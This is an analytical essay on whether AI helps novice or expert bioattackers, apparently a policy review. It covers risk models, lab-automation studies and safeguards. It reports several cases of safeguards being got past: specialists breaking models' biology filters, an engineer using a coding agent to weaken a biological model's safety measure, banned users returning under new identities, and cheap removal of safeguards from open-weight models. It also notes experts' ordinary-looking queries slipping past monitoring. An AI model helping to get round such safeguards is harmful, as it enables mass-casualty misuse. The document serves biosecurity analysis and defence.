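He argues that an agent could cause a global catastrophe only if it spreads by itself and is new to the people defending against it. But he thinks nobody can tell from a new agent's design whether it will spread, because at least 99% of the answer depends on the environment. He compares this to solving Y = X + 7 with no other information, which even a superintelligent AI couldn't do. The developers would have to test the agent, which is slow and expensive, and he estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He concludes that only a well-resourced group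 that set out to do harm could manage it.

A very hard step widens strong attackers' advantage over weak ones only if their resources improve their chances of passing it. Suppose we add a step to the two-step chain that a well-funded team passes one time in 100 and a novice one time in a million. The team's advantage rises from 9-fold to 90,000-fold, and no plausible number of novices could make up for it. But if passing that step were pure luck, and everyone had a 1 in 100 chance, the advantage would stay at 9-fold. The total risk would be much lower than without the step, but novices would account for the same share of it.

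Montague has a good argument that resources matter here, since testing takes money, staff and time. His estimate of how much harder the step is comes from theory, and he presents the whole model as a substitute for missing data. It also applies mainly to new agents. He thinks a known disease would be easier to contain because doctors would recognise it and know how to respond. That may prevent a global catastrophe, but a contained outbreak could still kill tens of thousands of people.

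Montague says Sandberg and Nelson found that weak attackers make up most of the danger, but their abstract limits this claim to short chains. For long chains, they and Montague agree that the likely culprit is a powerful attacker.

### A model with numbers

Righetti tries to put figures on all this for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a group of up to five makes a known virus, releases it and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. His model multiplies six terms:

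Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough money to try. L is the share who could make the virus in a working laboratory, given how long they would keep at it. O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles such as detection. R is the share who try in a given year, where trying means at least a month of effort. He puts E, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, at 20%, and D, the number of deaths if it does, at 2.5 million. In the terms used earlier, A is N, R is m, and L, O and E together make up p.

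He estimates A, L, O and R separately for people with wet-lab biology doctorates, people with STEM degrees and everyone else, then considers what would happen if AI passed two thresholds. One is the laboratory threshold described earlier, a gain of 10 percentage points for STEM graduates over three months. The other is a planning threshold, an average score of 7 out of 9 from a panel judging graduates' attack plans. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

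Righetti's report defines O inconsistently. The summary tables describe it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but in the body of the report it is the share who succeed. He gives people with doctorates a higher O because they have more convincing reasons for doing such work, which makes sense only if O measures success. His reported total of 89,000 people able to make and use a virus also fits that definition better, since multiplying his detailed baseline figures gives about 124,000 if O means success and about 306,000 if it means failure.

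The next table uses the figures from his executive summary, with O as the success rate. The last four rows are calculated from those figures and are not results he reports.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L), without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success (L), with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
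| Operational success (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people a year (R), without AI | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million people a year (R), with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Successful releases per 100 years, without AI | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Successful releases per 100 years, with AI | 1.2 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Share of the risk, without AI | 70% | 23% | 8% |
| Share of the risk, with AI | 18% | 63% | 19% |

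Righetti's own breakdown for the period before AI assistance puts the annual chance of an attack at 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% for the three groups, which also makes the PhDs' share 70%. He gives no equivalent breakdown for the scenario with AI. His detailed tables set O at 26%, not 33%, for people without doctorates. Using that figure would make the graduates' share with AI about 60%.

There are 133 graduates for every PhD. Without AI, a PhD is ten times as likely as a graduate to attempt an attack and about 40 times as likely to succeed, so the graduates together pose about a third as much risk as the PhDs. With AI, a PhD is only five times as likely to try and about seven times as likely to succeed, so the graduates together pose roughly four times as much risk as the PhDs.

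Overall, Righetti estimates that AI would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The number of people capable of an attack would rise about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk would rise only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to attempt an attack.

He doesn't raise O in this scenario, even though AI has passed the planning threshold. He reasons that people who can already make a virus without AI are unusually able, and that those who need AI would be less able. He assumes their weaker ability roughly cancels out the better planning advice.

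### How much uplift would it take?

Righetti's scenario involves much more laboratory uplift than anyone has measured. Active Site's trial ruled out a gain of 10 percentage points on its core sequence, at least for mid-2025 models and participants like its own.

Smaller gains would have much smaller effects. Active Site estimated, with wide uncertainty, that AI made novices 1.32 times as likely to complete the full sequence. If we multiply L by 1.32 for everyone without a doctorate and change nothing else in the model, the total risk rises by only about 10%, and PhDs still account for 63% of it. A fivefold gain would make the total about 2.2 times as high, which is close to the doubling that the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected from fivefold uplift.

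If nothing else changed, STEM graduates would pose as much risk as PhDs once about 3% of the graduates could succeed in the laboratory. Righetti estimates that 1% could today, with a 90% range of 0.1% to 4%. So graduates may already pose more risk than PhDs, though his central figures suggest they don't.

### What the reviewers thought

Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows the central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

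| | Righetti | All reviewers | Specialists only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, without AI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Deaths per year, without AI | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

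The reviewers broadly agreed with Righetti, but they had read a draft of his reasoning first, which probably pulled their answers towards his. They disagreed with one another, sometimes so much that their 90% ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap. The specialists expected a smaller effect from AI than Righetti did. They estimated that it would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000 and roughly triple the chance of an epidemic.

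Much of the uncertainty concerns how many people want to cause an epidemic and how often a release would start one. These unknowns affect the estimates both with and without AI, so the overlap between the two ranges doesn't mean AI might make no difference. If Righetti has overstated intent tenfold for every group, both probabilities fall tenfold, but AI still multiplies the risk by seven and each group's share stays the same. The model is therefore more reliable as a guide to how AI would change the risk than as an estimate of how large the risk is.

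The death figures probably understate expected harm. Righetti's 2,000 deaths a year appears to be the median of his simulations, but expected harm is an average, and a small chance of an enormous epidemic raises the average well above the median. If the uncertainty is lognormal, a common assumption for skewed quantities, his ranges imply averages about four times the medians.

### Are experts more likely to want an epidemic?

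The result that PhDs dominate today depends mostly on R. If all three groups were equally likely to try, PhDs would account for only 13% of the risk without AI. If Amodei is right that able people are less inclined to mass violence, their share would be even lower.

Righetti sets R higher for PhDs for several reasons. They are more likely to know that such an attack is possible. They also have a better chance of succeeding, and people are more willing to spend a year on a project that might work. He mentions Bruce Ivins as an example, although it isn't certain that Ivins sent the anthrax letters. The experts and forecasters he surveyed also thought PhDs much more likely to try, but he considers some of their answers unreasonably high and gives them little weight.

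None of this is strong evidence for a tenfold difference. The argument about incentives is the most convincing, but Righetti applies it unevenly. He doubles R for graduates and everyone else when AI improves their chances, but leaves it unchanged for PhDs, even though their chance of laboratory success also doubles. If their R doubled too, they would account for 30% of the risk with AI instead of 18%.

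The model also implies many attempts that nobody has noticed. At his rates, PhDs would make one attempt about every 22 years, graduates 0.6 a year and everyone else two a year. People without doctorates would make 98% of the attempts today but only about 30% of the successful ones. Graduates alone, at their present numbers, would have made about 18 attempts over 30 years, but a review of past cases for Righetti's report found about two that resembled the kind he has in mind.

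That gap may not be a mistake, because in the model only about one graduate in 300 who tries succeeds, and someone who gives up after a month of failed experiments may never be noticed. But R could also be several times too high for people without doctorates. In that case the total risk would be lower, and PhDs would account for a larger share of it.

The prediction about a future with AI is less sensitive to R. PhDs would have to be about 24 times as likely to try as graduates to account for half the risk then, compared with five times as likely in Righetti's figures. So we can be more confident in the prediction that very large uplift would make people without doctorates the main source of lone-attacker risk than in the claim that PhDs are the main source now.

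Intent and ability also multiply each other. When Righetti raises only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises only their R, to one attempt per million people, they stay below 33,000. With both changes, they exceed 100,000. Without the assumption that AI makes more people try, the extra risk in the AI scenario falls by nearly half. That assumption is plausible, but no uplift trial could test it.

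### How long would they keep trying?

Righetti assumes that about a third of people who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, 16% for six months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. He bases these estimates on past terrorist plots and a survey, and uses data on dieting and gym membership as a rough check.

These figures explain where his 1% laboratory success rate for graduates comes from. The survey's median answers gave a graduate a 0.8% chance after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. If 16% of people stop between three and six months, 8% between six months and a year, and 8% continue for at least a year, the average is:

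0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%

More than half of that comes from the 8% who last a year. The typical successful graduate today would therefore be unusually persistent, and persistence is another way a person without a doctorate can be a strong attacker.

A trial that finds a gain of 10 percentage points over three months measures the gain for people who stay for three months. In the AI scenario, Righetti adds the full 10 points to the success rate of all graduates who try, but he estimates that two-thirds of them would have given up before then. If only those who last three months get the benefit, the graduates' success rate rises to about 4%, not 11%. With the same correction for everyone else, the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.7%, compared with about 1.4% when we multiply his figures as they stand. Graduates would still be the largest source of risk, with about half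 the total.

The correction could be too large. People who continue for a year might gain more than 10 points, and a helpful model might keep some people from quitting. Early success encourages people to continue, and Active Site's participants with AI did get further through most of the tasks. But a model that often gave bad advice could lead more people to quit.

### Would their attacks do equal damage?

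The model gives every group the same E and D, so a PhD's virus is no more likely to start an epidemic than a novice's and kills no more people if it does. Both the specialists and the superforecasters who reviewed the model thought the chance of starting an epidemic would differ between groups.

Even a moderate difference in harm per release would matter. In the AI scenario, if the average successful release by a PhD did about five times as much harm as one by anyone else, PhDs would account for half the expected harm while making fewer than a fifth of the successful releases. A gap that large is quite possible because the largest epidemics account for much of the average death toll. In most of the sources and surveys Righetti compares, the average is between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but it falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when epidemics that kill more than 100 million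 people are excluded. If only experts could cause the largest epidemics, they could account for most of the expected deaths even if novices caused most of the outbreaks.

Righetti also models AI that helps find more dangerous viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%. Expected deaths, however, rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. He applies the increase to all three groups. If Montague is right that resources matter most for new agents, most of the increase should go to the strongest attackers, many of whom the model leaves out.

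### The missing groups and governments

Righetti's model excludes governments and groups of more than five people. It would exclude Aum Shinrikyo, which was too large, and the anthrax letters, because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. Its estimates therefore rest on indirect evidence. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because AI has the most room to improve their chances. He treats his results as a lower bound on total biological risk and says other scenarios need their own analysis.

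This limits what we can conclude from the model about weak and strong attackers in general. Its "experts" are individuals with doctorates, who are weak compared with a well-funded laboratory. Very few organised groups would be needed to change the result. For illustration, if one capable group somewhere in the world tried every 20 years and had a 20% chance of success, it would add a 1% annual chance of a successful release, which is more than all the lone attackers contribute without AI. In the AI scenario, the same group would account for about an eighth of the total if AI didn't help it, and more if it did.

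Writers disagree about how much risk these stronger attackers pose. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity and attributes most of the risk to non-state attackers. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. Montague reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about catastrophes of that scale because he thinks only a well-resourced programme could produce the weapon.

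The post describes its breakdown of risk as relying on "vibes and heuristics", and its claim about motive is as hard to check as Righetti's R. Although Montague gives more of an argument, he has no measurements either. They disagree mainly about whether future technology could make the hardest step easy enough for people with few resources.

The post attributes more than 80% of the risk from state weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorised release, because a government would rarely choose to use a weapon that could spread to its own people. Counting only people who intend to attack misses this risk, since a programme could cause an epidemic even if its leaders never meant to release anything. If AI helped the programme's scientists work with more dangerous agents, an accident could do more harm.

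## Will the difference last as AI does more of the skilled work?

The difference between what novices and experts can do with AI will probably shrink fastest for work done on a computer. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks instead of just answering questions, can already do some computer work that used to require a specialist. The difference should last longer in the laboratory, because even the most automated laboratories still depend on skilled staff.

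### Agents that operate specialist tools

Sandbrink's distinction between chatbots, which help novices, and biological design models, which help experts, made sense while people needed training to use a biological model. In an April 2026 analysis for GovAI, Luca Righetti, Kamile Lukosiute and James Black argue that coding agents are blurring that distinction. An agent can operate a biological model for someone who doesn't know how. It can also help people modify existing models, including by weakening their safety measures, and may eventually help them build new ones.

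Black, a specialist, spent several weeks showing that a safety measure in a public biological model could be weakened. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, later used Anthropic's Claude Code to reproduce much of his result in a weekend for about $760. She had helpful published work that Black had lacked, and the improvement on fresh test data was not statistically significant. The experiment also had no comparison group, and an AI engineer isn't a novice at this kind of task. The three writers think the experiment added little risk, because better public models already existed.

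At one point the agent didn't repeat an earlier correction, and Lukosiute didn't notice, which wasted about eight hours of computing. Later it got stuck on a technical problem she didn't understand. She kept telling it to try again, and after several failures it solved the problem. More expertise might have prevented the wasted hours, but persistence was enough to get past the technical problem.

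Better agents will help less if the main obstacle is a lack of data. GovAI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million, while producing its training data cost about $12 billion. GovAI thinks data may be a strong constraint on harmful models too, but is uncertain.

A larger test supports the claim that agents can operate specialist tools. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a protein-design project divided into a planning task and eight steps. Seven models refused every task, so the study didn't measure what they could do. Eleven experts did three of the tasks without AI. The table gives average scores out of 1 for the experts and the two best models.

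| Task | Experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running a design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best results | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The experts did best at hands-on use of software, the skill that supposedly kept novices out. But their lead was small, and Claude Sonnet 4 matched them.

### Advice and delegation

A chatbot mostly gives advice, which the user must understand, judge and carry out. When a user delegates to an AI agent, the user sets a goal and the agent chooses a method, does the work and tries to fix whatever goes wrong. People with money have always been able to delegate by hiring specialists, but a hired scientist would probably ask what the work was for.

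The earlier invented example of a five-step project shows why the user's skill matters less under delegation. Working alone, an expert has a 0.9 chance of completing each step and a novice has a 0.3 chance. Suppose an agent has a 0.8 chance of completing any step it takes over. The novice accepts the agent's work unchecked, so the chance stays at 0.8, while the expert catches and repairs half of the agent's failures, which raises it to 0.9.

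| Steps the agent does | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% | 59% | 243-fold |
| 3 | 4.6% | 59% | 13-fold |
| 4 | 12% | 59% | 4.8-fold |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 1.8-fold |

The novice's chance of success rises from almost zero to about one in three. The expert is no more likely to succeed than before but saves time, which could go toward attempting more projects. Even a single step that the novice can't delegate leaves a large gap between them. If that step is physical work, the expert is still almost five times as likely to succeed.

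The novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* would often have done better to leave the tasks to AI, since models working alone tended to beat them.

Even when people delegate work to AI agents, someone must still want to cause harm, obtain the materials, do whatever physical work machines can't, and decide whether the result is good enough. If agents did everything else equally well for everyone, which no published system comes close to doing, the risk from each group would depend only on its size and the share of its members who tried. In Righetti's scenario with AI, if all three education groups had the same chance of success, people with biology doctorates would account for about 1% of the risk, science and engineering graduates for 23%, and everyone else for 76%.

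### How much laboratory work can AI do?

AI can direct some experiments well if people do the physical work. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 made a routine, harmless procedure 79 times as efficient. Scientists carried out the model's suggestions and reported the results, but didn't guide it. OpenAI also tested a robot on an early version of the improved procedure. The robot's absolute yield was about a tenth of what people achieved, but it got 89% of their relative improvement, which was enough to show which version of the procedure was better.

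Agents can also write the instructions for a laboratory robot. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a standard laboratory procedure. In simulation, two recent models got perfect scores on all ten attempts. Nine human experts, who had up to five hours and no AI, averaged 20%. The experts were biologists who could program, but they did not need experience with this kind of robot to take part, so their score probably understates what a specialist in laboratory automation could do.

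The researchers then used an older OpenAI model to run a real robot, and all three experiments succeeded. A human assistant told the model where the materials were and passed on any error messages, but left it to correct its own code. This is close to delegation, and the assistant needed to know little biology. However, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. The materials were also ready-made, so the model did not have to make the kind of choice that stopped many of Active Site's participants.

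The largest of these projects connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which carries out experiments that customers specify by computer. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the model designed 29,527 mixtures for making a harmless protein. The laboratory tested them over six months, or about 160 a day. The best one cut the cost of the protein by 40% from the previous record.

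Smith and colleagues say people mainly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. But Ginkgo's staff also solved a problem with inconsistent results, improved some of the biological ingredients, and obtained new ones the model had suggested. Partway through, the team gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance jumped in the same round, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations significant. More than 40 of the paper's authors worked at Ginkgo, which gives some idea of how much expertise supported the model.

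AutoDNA, a Chinese system whose results *Nature* published on 4 November 2026, goes further in letting users state a goal in ordinary language. Experts usually have to configure an automated laboratory's instruments and set its rules in advance (Jiang, 2026, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*). AutoDNA's agents plan the experiment, run the equipment and revise the plan when they get results. In one demonstration, the system used 11,382 equipment operations to store digital information in DNA and recover it correctly.

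People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared materials, restocked supplies and dealt with a few equipment failures, so even if users don't need much expertise themselves, someone else has to supply it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, adds that people interpreted some of the results, and that the demonstrations didn't involve cells or animals. He thinks automated laboratories can reduce the tacit knowledge a user needs, but that the AutoDNA study doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work or measure how much these laboratories would help them.

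Long automated experiments also need very reliable equipment. If all 11,382 operations had to work and failures were independent, each operation would need to be about 99.994% reliable for the system to have a 50% chance of finishing without help. In practice, a system can retry some failed operations. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command in a physical laboratory can damage equipment or waste scarce materials, so agents need to be more reliable there than in a conversation.

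### The case that experts will keep their lead

Experts may stay ahead because they are better at directing agents and checking their work. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes agents that used laboratory robots to find molecules that bind to cancer targets. In one experiment, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but control samples showed that the molecule didn't really recognise the target. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that the system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Scientists still review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot. A novice who didn't know to ask for a control might have accepted the false result.

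Agents also produce more ideas than anyone can test. A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, and researchers chose some to test. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* notes that people also set the boundaries of the research and did some physical tasks. An expert who can pick the most promising ideas will waste less time and material than a novice who can't.

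The protein-design study suggests how much an expert could add. Cai and colleagues estimate the chance of completing the whole project by multiplying the success rates for the eight steps, which gives about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the failures came from two steps that depended on biological knowledge, each of which the model completed perfectly only three times in ten. If an expert always got those two steps right and left the rest to the model, the chance would rise to 30%. The experts in the study didn't attempt either step, so we don't know how often they would get them right.

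Running the laboratory also takes skill. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that automated laboratories now operate around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy, but that graduate students still have to fix the robots.

Experts may not remain better at checking, which weakens this argument. In the protein-design study, the best models already beat experts at choosing among results, although those results came from a computer and had a known answer. The Scale AI and SecureBio team thinks we are reaching the point where even experts can't reliably evaluate what models do. In Anthropic's planning trial, Claude Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist in charge.

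Experts could also stay ahead by choosing harder projects. As agents become reliable at routine work, novices may catch up on that work while experts use the same agents for projects too unusual to delegate completely. The remaining gap matters less for safety if a novice can cause serious harm with routine projects alone.

### How to tell whether the gap is closing

The most direct test would be to give novices and experts the same agent and the same harmless project, and also have the agent do the project alone. If all three did equally well, the user's skill would no longer matter for that project. If experts with the agent did better than both novices with the agent and the agent alone, the experts' direction or checking would still be improving the results. With the success rates in the invented example, 33% for novices and 59% for experts, researchers would need about 70 people in each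 group for a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers should repeat the test with newer models and include harder projects each time. On a fixed project, the gap between experts and novices will eventually disappear simply because everyone succeeds. If the gap closes on routine projects but reappears on harder ones, experts have kept their lead on the harder work. If it also closes on the harder projects while many attempts at them still fail, that would be much better evidence that expertise is losing its value.

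It would also help to record each time a person intervenes and what they needed to know. Telling an agent to keep trying, passing on an error message or refilling a machine requires little training, whereas recognising a false result or working out why an ingredient is behaving inconsistently may require a lot. The number of interventions per thousand operations would show whether a laboratory was becoming more autonomous, but it could fall even as the remaining problems became harder to solve.

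A laboratory could then ask people without biological training to run harmless projects, with its specialists stepping in only for safety. If the novices finished about as many projects as the specialists normally do, the laboratory would have replaced much of the specialists' skill. If work stopped whenever something unexpected happened, the laboratory would still depend on its specialists, even if the AI agents could complete every routine step.

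## Which safeguards suit which kind of attacker?

Withholding information and materials works best against novices, who need a lot of explicit help and rarely have a legitimate reason to order what the work requires. Experts ask fewer questions, their questions resemble ordinary research, and some of them already work in laboratories that hold dangerous agents. Knowing who an expert is usually helps more than withholding information and materials. Governments can get around most restrictions, so other countries have to deter them.

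RAND (2026) reached a similar conclusion in an August strategy that proposes nine overlapping safeguards. It suggests that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with few resources, while well-funded groups and states are more likely to respond to higher costs or a greater risk of being caught. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the strategy covers only catastrophes at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, so its priorities may not suit smaller attacks like the Oregon poisonings.

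### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that a model must judge whether a request is legitimate using only what the user supplies. Some developers also use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Claude Fable 5, a public model based on Mythos 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model.

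An imperfect filter can still ruin a novice's project, because a novice needs many answers and the filter has a chance to block each one. If a novice needs 20 explicit answers and the filter has a 30% chance of blocking each, the chance that all 20 get through is 0.7^20, or less than 0.1%. If an expert needs only three answers, and the questions look so ordinary that the filter has a 5% chance of blocking each, all three get through 86% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the true gap is probably smaller because real users can ask again or look elsewhere.

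Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar case in computer crime. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator but was less consistent when the individual tasks looked harmless.

The Scale AI and SecureBio study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, goes too far in concluding that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. It reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. The researchers inferred this figure from what participants wrote, so someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having no difficulty. Participants were also answering test questions about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, and developers may have chosen to allow many of those questions.

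The study also barely tested classifiers of the kind Anthropic now uses. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had applied its classifiers only to the Claude Opus 4 family, and only 11% of participants used Opus 4. The result is good evidence that refusals did little to stop novices from getting help with hard biology questions in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about explicit requests for weapons or about newer safeguards.

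Some safeguards have become harder to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that its specialists had got past the safeguards of every system they examined. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. A novice would probably need longer, unless someone had already shared a method. The Amazon team's successful retest with added safeguards is also encouraging, though it covered only one developer's model.

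The Scale AI and SecureBio team suggests that a plausible wrong answer might deter people better than a refusal, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. This would work better on novices, who have more trouble than experts recognising bad advice. But a model that deliberately misled suspicious users would also mislead any scientist it misjudged, and a false answer about a pathogen could endanger laboratory staff. An open refusal seems better for models that scientists rely on.

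### Account monitoring

A user who is only refused can easily try again. With monitoring, each attempt adds to a record that the developer can review. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers outside the live conversation to look for attempts to get round its safeguards. It can then investigate the account, restrict it to weaker models or close it.

Monitoring prompts for suspicious activity works best against people who need prolonged help. Participants with AI access in Active Site's study sent roughly 850 prompts each. If 1% of an attacker's prompts looked suspicious, a project of that length would produce eight or nine warnings. A novice who persists is more likely to succeed in the laboratory, but also gives the developer more time to notice. An expert who asked five ordinary-looking questions might never trigger a warning.

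Anthropic's five published biology cases show how hard it is to judge experts' intent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the users were working scientists and that Anthropic couldn't assert they intended harm. In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research. The request's content alone could have fitted legitimate vaccine research. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* says the applicant's institutional affiliation was one reason Anthropic found the request suspicious.

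Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in that case, but the operator later returned under new identities. In another case, the safeguards kept a researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker models, which Anthropic estimated gave only limited uplift. So classifiers can reduce how much an expert gains even when they don't stop the project.

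Monitoring also produces false alarms, because very few users intend harm. Suppose 100 out of 10 million users are planning an attack, and a system flags 90% of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the flags will be right. If the system also requires a second, independent warning sign that is equally accurate, it will flag 81 attackers and about 10 innocent people, so most of its flags will be right.

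Real warning signs aren't independent, since a legitimate virologist could easily show both. But the calculation helps explain why RAND wants AI companies, suppliers and governments to pool information. Signs that each organisation would reasonably ignore may reveal a pattern only when combined. RAND notes that no single company, agency or country can build the shared system needed to do this.

Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that in 30 days Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity. That may currently be few enough for people to investigate, but investigators may still be unable to tell what the researchers intend.

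### Verified access for researchers

Strict filters burden legitimate scientists most because their questions most closely resemble an attacker's. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need to grow the pathogen the vaccine targets. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions.

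By August, Anthropic had retrained the classifier and reduced these interruptions by about 85%. The improvement mainly helped students, healthcare workers and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still didn't answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so biologists couldn't use it for professional research. The 85% figure measures interruptions to users, not how many dangerous requests get through.

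Verified access can reduce this burden. The developer checks who a scientist is and where they work, then gives them a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has vetted some users by hand, examining whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with Anthropic's policies and how well they protect information. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved scientists access to several models with safeguards that allow more biology work. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company is working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life science research and has begun enrolling participants. OpenAI similarly limits GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved organisations.

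These checks should stop most novices and many intermediate-skill actors. The biology graduate in our earlier example, who had no laboratory post, would probably not qualify. Checks on institutions also help distinguish between users in a way that refusals can't, because a scientist at a foreign military laboratory may ask exactly the same question as one at a children's hospital. Bettelheim and Owens quote Anthropic's conclusion that it will need information about accounts and institutions to establish whether users are legitimate.

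Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, goes further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). He calls for limiting the most capable biology models to trusted researchers and denying them to scientists in Russia, China and North Korea.

Verified access does much less against a trusted insider. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, as the FBI concluded, the attacker would probably have passed a check of his employer and qualifications. The checks could also exclude honest scientists who work independently or at institutions the developer doesn't know. A developer could reduce that harm by accepting references and reviewing rejected applications, but this would take time and staff.

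Even so, a company that can't identify its users may have to restrict everyone. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that when the US government barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had no immediate way to check identities, so it withdrew both models. Anthropic's revised policy lets it ask some users for proof of identity but exempts business subscriptions.

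### Limits on open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can filter requests and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so the developer loses this control once it releases the model. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found that several open-weight models had abilities comparable to those of the leading models, and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove.

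Downloadable models limit what refusals can achieve on any model. If an attacker can download a model nearly as good as the best hosted one, strict filters on the hosted model deny them only its extra capability. Guerra says many "capable actors" could remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, which probably leaves out most novices for now. But novices' lack of skill is weak protection, because a skilled person could share an altered model, and coding agents can already do some of the technical work.

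Developers can keep a model's weights private, delay their release, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. GovAI argues that if the missing data is public, leaving it out only slows people down. It recommends verified access for the most powerful biological models and stronger controls on new datasets about dangerous viruses. Guerra would like safeguards that resist tampering, but she isn't sure anyone will be able to build them.

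Open-weight models help researchers study AI and let organisations run a model without relying on another company. Restricting all of them would sacrifice these benefits, so it makes sense to test each model and restrict only those that would add serious risk. More than 100 researchers have endorsed biosecurity tests before release, but GovAI cites a finding that developers carried them out for fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases.

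### DNA synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This can stop an attacker whichever AI model they used, including an open-weight one with no safeguards. GovAI expects physical controls like this to be harder for AI agents to get round than refusals.

Screening works better against novices and intermediate-skill actors than against experts, for much the same reason as verified access. A person with no institution behind them would struggle to justify a suspicious order. An expert at a recognised laboratory may have a good explanation or already have legitimate access to the material. A state programme is even harder to stop because it can rely on its own suppliers.

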